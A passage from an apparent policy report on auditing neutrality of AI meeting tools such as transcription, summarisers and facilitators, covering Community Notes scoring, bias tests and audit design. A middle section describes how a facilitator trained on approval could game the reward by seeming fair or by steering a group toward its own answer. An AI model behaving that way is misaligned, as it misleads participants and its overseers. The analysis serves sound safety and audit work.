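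Exposure is harder to equalise than error rates, because a ranked list has only one top position. Singh and Joachims dealt with this by choosing how often each item appears in each position, instead of a single order. The software searches for the most useful mix of orders that satisfies a constraint, such as keeping average exposure proportional to usefulness. For the two residents' questions with merits of 51 and 49, that constraint would put the better one first 54 percent of the time.

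Varying the order of items between readers works well on a feed that thousands of people open. A council meeting has one agenda, so one question comes first and its author gets the whole advantage that evening. The council could show different orders to different members, but that would be private curation, and nobody would know which question the others had read first. Alternating the order over a year of meetings would let everyone see the same list at each meeting and would be fair on average to people who attend regularly.

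### Rewarding approval across camps

X's Community Notes tries to find contributions that opposing camps both accept. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X publishes a note only if enough people "from different points of view" find it helpful. The core model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

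A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first two terms, $\mu$ and $i_u$, measure how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The software also places each rater and each note on a line, at $f_u$ and $f_n$, so that raters who judge notes alike end up close together. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when a rater and a note are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures the note's appeal beyond its own side.

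The software fits this model by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times heavier for $i$ than for $f$ (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). It therefore tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint when it can. To qualify, a note needs $i_n \geq 0.40$ and $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

Here is how two notes about the bridge might do, ignoring the penalties. Half the raters want the bridge closed ($f_u = 1$) and half want it open ($f_u = -1$). The average rater's generosity, $\mu + i_u$, is 0.4.

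| Note | Average rating from those for closure | Average rating from those against | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weight limit is eighteen tons" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| "The council votes on Tuesday" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Pratt's note fails even if it is correct, because the model has no information about the bridge. If Dunne's supporters keep rejecting the figure, more ratings won't help.

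The rule is better at blocking bad notes than at publishing good ones. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but X publishes only about 9 percent of all notes. *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covers 283 misleading posts. For 209 of them (74 percent), users had proposed accurate notes that X didn't display.

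A single line may also be too simple to represent how people disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But a council that wanted support from both sides of the bridge debate would first have to decide which divisions count.

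Community Notes also needs far more raters than a meeting has. If $\bar{r}$ is what remains of a note's average rating after subtracting generosity and viewpoint, the penalties reduce its score after $k$ ratings to roughly

$$i_n = \bar{r}\,\frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

The note about Tuesday has $\bar{r} = 0.5$, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With nine raters, a note would need $\bar{r}$ of about 0.8, which is impossible here because even unanimous ratings of 1 leave only 0.6 after subtracting generosity. A council would have to lower the penalties, which would make it easier for a few allies to push a note through.

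People can game cross-camp approval by pretending to belong to the other camp. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, working together, could suppress notes they targeted. X has added safeguards, including software that looks for groups who rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026).

### Swapped pairs and written principles

To train a language model to ignore who is speaking, a developer can give it two versions of a transcript, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in the speakers' names. The loss then includes a penalty for treating them differently:

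$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D\big(M(x), M(x')\big)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how good the summary is, $D$ measures how much the two summaries differ once the names are swapped back, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model can do well by summarising every transcript as "Residents discussed the bridge". Swain and colleagues describe a similar method in earlier speech research, where altering a speaker's apparent gender, age or education while keeping the words the same reduced differences in error rates between groups.

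Swapping names is a poor test when it matters who is speaking. The fire chief's estimate of an ambulance's journey time deserves more weight than Dunne's, and training on swapped names could teach the model to ignore that difference.

To train the model to treat opposed views equally, the developer swaps positions instead. One version might have Vu say that a year's closure is justified, and the other that it isn't, with equally good reasons. This suits questions of value but not questions of fact, because swapping "eighteen tons" for "forty tons" would train the model to treat a correct figure and a wrong one alike.

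Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding responses that come closer to a set of character traits. Under one trait, readers shouldn't be able to tell whether Claude is liberal or conservative. Under others, it should explain several perspectives and avoid strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should also give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not offer unsolicited opinions.

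OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, include a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises it as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. In a meeting it isn't obvious who "the user" is. Dunne, Pratt and the clerk who set up the program all have some claim to be the user, and they may want different things from the program.

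### What the companies' tests measure

Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair asking for similar help from opposing political perspectives. Another model judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. All six models are now more than a year old, but the method is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

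Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of the pairs GPT-5 checked, whereas human judges in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

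OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions that covered each of 100 topics from five political perspectives. A judge checked the answers for five faults, such as covering one side more fully or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

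These tests provide only limited evidence about meetings. They do show whether a model makes less effort for one side, and a model that does so in private conversations will probably do so in a group. But each prompt comes from one person, and Anthropic notes that its test covers only a single response to a short prompt. A model can write three good paragraphs for Dunne and three for Pratt when they ask separately. When both speak in the same meeting, it has to divide a 100-word summary between them. It could favour whoever spoke first, spoke longest or had the most supporters, and the paired prompts would not reveal this.

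Cunningham and colleagues tested summaries of European Parliament debates and found that people who spoke mid-debate tended to fare worse. Each training pair for a group facilitator should therefore consist of whole conversations. The developer could keep the arguments the same and change who makes them, in what order and with how many allies.

### Why participants' approval is a risky reward

The easiest way to train a facilitator would be to ask participants how fair it was and reward high ratings. Suppose one style of facilitating ignores Pratt, who rates it 2 out of 5, but pleases the other four members of the group, who each rate it 5. Another style gets 4 from everyone. The first style averages 4.4 and the second 4.0, so training on the average favours the style that ignores Pratt.

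Rewarding the lowest rating instead of the average would fix that case, but only because Pratt knows that the facilitator ignored him. Hale never heard the number eighteen and might give full marks to a summary that left it out. Participants can judge only what they perceive, and the facilitator controls part of that. It can learn to thank people by name and announce that everyone has contributed, which is easier than finding out what a quiet person knows. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, people praised facilitators for including everyone even though participation hadn't become more equal.

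Written principles can introduce the same problem. In one of the traits Anthropic wrote for Claude, Claude says it wants to "come across as thoughtful and fair". A judge that sees only the response can reward it for seeming fair, but can't check whether it misrepresents what someone said.

Rewarding people for agreement can also change what they say. In September 2022, Community Notes began to score contributors on whether their ratings matched the final verdict, and new contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent after this change. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after it, the correlation between shared viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

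Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as minority raters conforming to keep their privileges. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so other changes could have contributed. The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if those raters usually disagree with the majority. A facilitator trained to produce agreement could put similar pressure on people like Pratt if they learned that it moved on faster when they dropped their objections.

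### Rewards built from measured outcomes

A developer could reward what happened in the discussion instead of how people felt about it. Every such measure has a shortcut, though.

| Reward | How a system could score well without being fair |
|---|---|
| More distinct facts mentioned | Ask for trivial facts |
| Equal speaking time | Press quiet people to fill time, and cut off others mid-argument |
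| A low miss rate for every speaker | Show each speaker for a fraction of a second |
| Speakers confirm their part of the summary | Write sentences too vague to dispute |
| The same decisions as groups without the system | Do nothing |

Combining several measures makes the shortcuts harder to use, because a vague summary that everyone confirms would lose points for the facts it omits. The developer then has to decide how many facts justify one interruption, and the people in the meeting should have as much say in that as the developer.

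The measurements also can't come from the system being trained, because a detector doesn't count the turns it misses. A separate microphone at each seat would fix this during training, even if the finished product didn't have them.

Another option is to train facilitators on hidden-profile tasks like the one Alsobay and colleagues used, where the developer knows which city is best and can reward the facilitator when the group chooses it. This would address the weakness they found, that groups heard more facts without choosing better. But the model sees the chat, so it could earn the reward by adding up the facts itself and pressing the group to accept its answer. If it did the same in the council chamber, where there is no known right answer, it would be steering the members. A developer could give the reward only when members explain their choice using facts they brought up themselves, but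 a person or another model would have to judge those explanations.

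## How neutrality could be audited

A council can't see how a supplier trained its software, so it has to judge the product by its output. At least four tests could help, and each suits a different definition of neutrality.

| Test | What it can check | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a meeting with voices, faces or names swapped | Blindness to identity | How often the system misses people in real meetings |
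| Compare the output with the unprocessed record | Equal miss rates, equal exposure, exposure proportional to speech | Why the system misses someone |
| Give the system opposed arguments of equal quality | Equal treatment of opposed views | Whether the group decides differently |
| Randomly assign groups to use the system or not | No change in the decision | Whether a change was for the better |

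### Replaying a meeting with one thing changed

An auditor first records a scripted meeting with a separate microphone for each speaker, then makes a second version that differs in one respect. Someone else might speak Pratt's lines with the same timing, or the auditor might change his name in the transcript. The auditor plays both versions into the product as the council has installed it and records what comes out at Hale's end. They would put a loudspeaker in Pratt's seat to test the room's microphones, and would have to feed video directly to the camera software to test it with a different face. Each version needs several runs because generated summaries vary from run to run.

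Suppose the script has 200 short turns. The system loses 15 of them only in the soft voice, loses 3 only in the strong voice, and treats the other 182 the same in both. If the voice made no difference, each of those 18 turns would be equally likely to be lost in either voice, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The system lost 12 more turns in the soft voice, which raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points. This result applies to one pair of voices, so the auditor would need to test many pairs before saying anything about soft voices in general.

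The auditor also has to decide what to hold constant. Playing both voices at the same volume tests whether pitch and accent matter, but it removes the quietness that probably causes most of Pratt's trouble. Changing the voice and the volume separately would show how much each contributes.

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, ran a replay test on OpenAI's Whisper. They took 241 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and made seven altered versions of each, such as one with silence added at the start. They then checked the transcripts for hallucinations, which are words that don't correspond to anything on the recording. Three changes made hallucinations significantly more common: adding white noise throughout, adding loud everyday noise throughout, and cutting the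 recording off mid-sentence. After a cut, Whisper sometimes added a word or two that seemed to complete the sentence.

If a council feeds one product's output into another, the auditor should test each product separately and also replay the meeting through the whole chain. For example, if the noise suppressor cuts off the end of Pratt's sentence, the transcription program may add an ending that Pratt didn't say. Separate tests would miss this error.

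Replays are less useful for facilitator programs, because the people in a recording can't respond to the program's first prompt. The auditor can compare when and how the program first intervenes in each version, but can learn very little from what happens after that.

### Comparing the output with the unprocessed record

To find out how often the system misses Pratt in real meetings, an auditor needs the original sound and pictures from separate equipment, such as a microphone at each seat and a fixed camera that films the whole room.

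Two people go through the original and list every turn, including one-second remarks, before they see what reached the remote members. They also need a rule for deciding whether a turn got through. For sound, a turn could count if someone who wasn't at the meeting can write down its main point after hearing only the processed version. For a summary, the list should include each point's conditions and which remark it answered, or the auditor won't notice that Ibarra's ambulance route is missing from the summary. The auditor can then calculate each person's miss rate, minutes in close-up and close-up time per minute of speech.

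Pratt's miss rate could be high because of his voice, his seat in the third row or a faulty microphone. If people changed seats between meetings and his miss rate stayed high wherever he sat, his seat probably wouldn't be the cause. A replay could then test whether his voice was.

### Putting opposed arguments in the same meeting

Unlike the AI companies' tests of political bias, this test puts both sides' arguments into the same transcript.

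The auditor writes pairs of contributions, one for closing the bridge and one against, matched for length, clarity and amount of evidence. The auditor keeps the pairs that people from both camps rate about equally good, then makes several versions of each transcript, changing which argument comes first, who makes it and how many others agree.

The table shows why the different versions matter. It gives an invented example of how many words a summary devotes to each argument.

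| | When it comes first | When it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| For closure | 40 | 25 |
| Against closure | 36 | 21 |

When the argument for closure comes first, it gets 40 words and the opposing argument gets 21. Coming first accounts for 15 words of that gap and arguing for closure for only 4, so an auditor who tested only this order might wrongly report a strong bias toward closure. For a facilitator program, the auditor could count follow-up questions instead of words, or measure how long the program lets a topic run before moving on.

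The test's weak point is the judgement that two arguments are equally good. Arguments that both sides rate alike may be the blander ones, so a system could pass and still mishandle the sharp objections that change minds. The method also suits questions of value better than questions of fact, as does training on swapped positions.

### Randomly assigning groups

Only an experiment with real groups can show whether a system changes decisions. The auditor gives many groups the same question and randomly chooses which ones use the product. Everyone votes privately before the discussion and again afterwards. The auditor has to specify what the other groups get instead, such as untreated sound, a full transcript or a human chair, because the result depends on that comparison. The auditor also has to measure the decision, the course of the discussion and people's impressions separately, because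 the experiments on AI facilitators showed that one can change without the others.

An average effect of zero doesn't prove the system is neutral. Suppose a noise suppressor helps whichever side has the louder speakers. It would push some groups toward closure and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out. To detect this, the auditor could recruit loud and quiet speakers, randomly assign them to argue for or against closure, and check whether the suppressor helps the loud side.

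If a decision changes, this test can't show whether it improved. A task with a known best answer, such as the hidden-profile task, would help.

### How large an audit has to be

Suppose a system misses 5 percent of turns by people with strong voices and 8 percent of turns by people with soft voices. An auditor who doesn't know this wants to find out whether the rates differ. If every turn were independent, the number needed from each group would be

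$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (called 80 percent power) of detecting the difference if it does exist. The result is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475+0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

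But turns by the same person aren't independent. If the system misses one of Pratt's remarks, it is more likely to miss his next one, so twenty turns from Pratt contain less information than one turn each from twenty people. With $m$ turns per speaker and a correlation of $\rho$ between turns by the same speaker, the auditor has to multiply the total by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 turns per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. The auditor now needs about 3,060 turns from 153 speakers in each group, or 306 speakers altogether.

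Recording the same people for longer hardly reduces the number of speakers needed. With 100 turns from each person, the audit would still need 115 speakers per group, and no number of turns could bring that below 106. The requirement also depends heavily on the correlation. Rounded figures that Mei and colleagues published for word errors imply a correlation of about 0.17, which would raise the requirement to about 220 speakers per group. Missed turns may behave differently from word errors, so an auditor should run a small pilot before choosing a sample size.

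One council can't supply 306 speakers, but it can check for a large difference between two people. If the camera misses 30 percent of Pratt's turns and 2 percent of Dunne's, the same formula calls for 23 turns from each, although it is rough for samples this small. At six turns a meeting, Pratt would reach 23 in four meetings. That would show that the camera misses Pratt more often than Dunne in this room, but not whether the product disadvantages soft-voiced people generally.

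Experiments on decisions need even more people, because each group produces only one decision. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of groups that vote for closure, an auditor would need about 385 groups in each condition. The hidden-profile experiment by Alsobay and colleagues had about 70.

Showing that a system doesn't steer is harder still, since a small experiment that finds no effect may have missed one. The auditor has to choose a margin in advance and show that any effect is smaller. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, that would take about 1,700 groups per condition, even if the system had no effect. Anyone assessing a supplier's claim to have proved that its facilitator doesn't influence decisions should ask how many groups the supplier tested.

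### How an auditor's choices can change the result

A large audit can still mislead if the auditor counts the wrong things. Mei and colleagues demonstrated this in an audit of six commercial speech recognition services, using interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. Every service's word error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia.

The direction of that gap was consistent, but its size and the ranking of the services depended heavily on decisions that auditors often treat as routine. The table gives results for speakers with aphasia.

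| Choice | One way | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove "um" and "uh" before comparing transcripts | Rev AI gets 78% of words wrong, the worst of the six | Rev AI gets 20% wrong, the best of the six |
| Compare all recordings or only similar ones | Google's gap between people with and without aphasia is 6 points | The gap is 1 point |
| Give every word or every recording equal weight | Whisper gets 14% wrong | Whisper gets 23% wrong |
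| Combine all types of aphasia or separate them | The average across services is 15% wrong | From 12% for the mildest type to 31% for the most severe |

Most of the services left out fillers such as "um" by default. If the auditor's reference transcript keeps them, each omission counts as an error. Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia what they wanted, and all six who answered chose the cleanest version, without fillers, fragments or repetitions. That is a small sample, and a speech therapist might want every repetition, but it is sensible to ask the speakers before deciding what counts as an error. A council should be careful about how far the cleaning goes, because removing "I think" as well would make Pratt sound more certain than he was.

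**Matching.** Mei and colleagues compared recordings with similar speakers, background noise and word counts. The gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points but remained statistically significant for every service. Matching helps show whether the software handles comparable speech equally well. However, people with aphasia averaged 27 words per recording and the others 100, so matching on length removes part of what makes aphasic speech different. An auditor who matched Pratt's three-word remarks with three-word remarks by Dunne would similarly hide the disadvantage of speaking briefly. An audit should therefore report the gap both with and without matching.

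Error rates were higher when every recording counted equally, which suggests that the services did worse on short recordings. For a meeting, counting each turn equally makes more sense, so that a short objection carries as much weight as a long speech.

An audit could also test subgroups separately. Whisper came third out of six for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia and last for those with the most severe, although only 12 speakers had the most severe type. "Soft-voiced" may also be too broad a category, since a product could work well for soft-voiced people who sit near a microphone and fail for those who sit farther away.

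The settings made a large difference too. Microsoft's default model got 79 percent of words wrong because it often stopped transcribing when a speaker paused for a long time. Google's default got 57 percent wrong. Mei and colleagues switched to better models from both companies, which performed about as well as the other services. That was fair for comparing what the companies could do, but a customer who kept the default would have had the worse model. An auditor working for a council should test the settings the council uses.

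Word error rates can also hide the most harmful mistakes. Mei and colleagues found hallucinations in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia. In an example from earlier research, a speaker mentioned a viral illness, and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Hallucinations affected only about 0.9 percent of recordings, but the true figure could be higher because the researchers manually checked only the transcripts with the worst scores. An audit of a meeting summary should count invented statements separately from omissions, because a promise falsely attributed to Ibarra could do more damage than several missing words.

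The services have changed since Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023. But *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers in which the best of four systems still had a median word error rate of about 21 percent on the speech of people with aphasia. All four also underrepresented verbs, so a transcript of a council meeting might not show whether a speaker wanted a bridge closed or repaired.

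### Different versions and unannounced updates

Hale's sound passes through the council's equipment, the meeting service and Hale's own laptop, so a recording from another member's computer may not match what Hale heard. An auditor could join the meeting from several computers with different settings and connection speeds, record what each one receives and compare the recordings with the original. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to study X without the platform's help, and a similar method might work for meetings that run in a browser.

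Updates are harder to deal with, because a supplier can change the model between meetings. Mei and colleagues collected all their transcripts within two weeks, and for each service they ran both groups of speakers on the same day, so that the effect of an update couldn't be mistaken for a difference between the groups. By the time they published in June 2026, Google had released two newer versions of the model they tested.

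A council could keep a fixed set of test recordings and replay them every month and before any important vote. If remarks that used to get through started to disappear, the council would know that something had changed. The set should include voices like Pratt's, and the council should keep it private, since a supplier who had the recordings could tune the product to do well on them.

### Private speech in the logs

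An audit needs the unprocessed record, which also contains private speech. Auditors can avoid this problem by using scripted meetings, but they can't learn from those how the system performs in real ones. For real meetings, the council could let auditors work on its computers and take away only counts and scores.

Even the scores can be sensitive. A list of whose speech the system often misses could suggest that someone has a speech disorder. Removing names doesn't help much in a small council, where everyone knows who speaks quietly. To compare groups, auditors may also need to know people's age, ethnicity or health. The most useful breakdowns are also the easiest to trace to individuals.

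Mei and colleagues used an existing research collection of interviews and opted out of letting the transcription services train on the recordings. Auditors of meeting software should do the same, because otherwise an audit meant to protect speakers could give the supplier their recordings to train on.

### Who can get access

Suppliers control much of what an auditor can see, and social media companies have shown how quickly they can restrict it. Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

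Auditors can use an ordinary copy of the product to replay a meeting or compare the product's output with the original, although the terms of use might forbid it. Mei and colleagues tested transcription services this way, and Dubois and colleagues had earlier tested captions on commercial platforms. The evidence on other meeting equipment is less independent. Microsoft researchers ran the camera tests reported by Cutler, Gurvich and their colleagues, and most of the noise suppression studies used research models.

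Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from some companies to study "systemic risks", which include discrimination and harm to civic discourse or elections. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including some at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Since 29 October 2025, those who also belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge can apply for non-public data. A national regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request.

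The non-public data would be very useful for studying curation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples, including what individual users saw, results of experiments with new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. Commercial grounds don't automatically entitle companies to refuse access. To protect personal data, regulators can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment.

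However, Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are 28 of them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, includes no meeting software. Microsoft appears only for Bing, and Google only for Search, Play, Maps, Shopping and YouTube. ChatGPT has been listed as a search engine since 31 August, but it is unclear whether researchers could use Article 40 to study the meeting summaries it writes.

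Attracting more users probably wouldn't bring meeting software under Article 40. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that WhatsApp qualified because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a large audience. Its private messages, voice calls and video calls remain outside the definition of an online platform. A closed meeting on Zoom or Teams is much more like a WhatsApp call than a channel, so it would probably be excluded too. The boundary is less clear for large groups. ILP Lab's *Group chats under the DSA*, a study requested by a Dutch regulator, compares a strict reading of the exclusion with an alternative.

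Regulators can also demand data under Article 40, but only from the same very large services, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* shows. Even where the law applies, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers hinder research.

A council that is about to buy the software can make audit access a condition of the contract, so it doesn't need Article 40. It could require notice of every update, a way to export what each listener received, and permission to publish the audit results. A small council may not have enough bargaining power to insist on these terms alone. Several councils buying together would have more, and they might also be able to find the 306 speakers between them.
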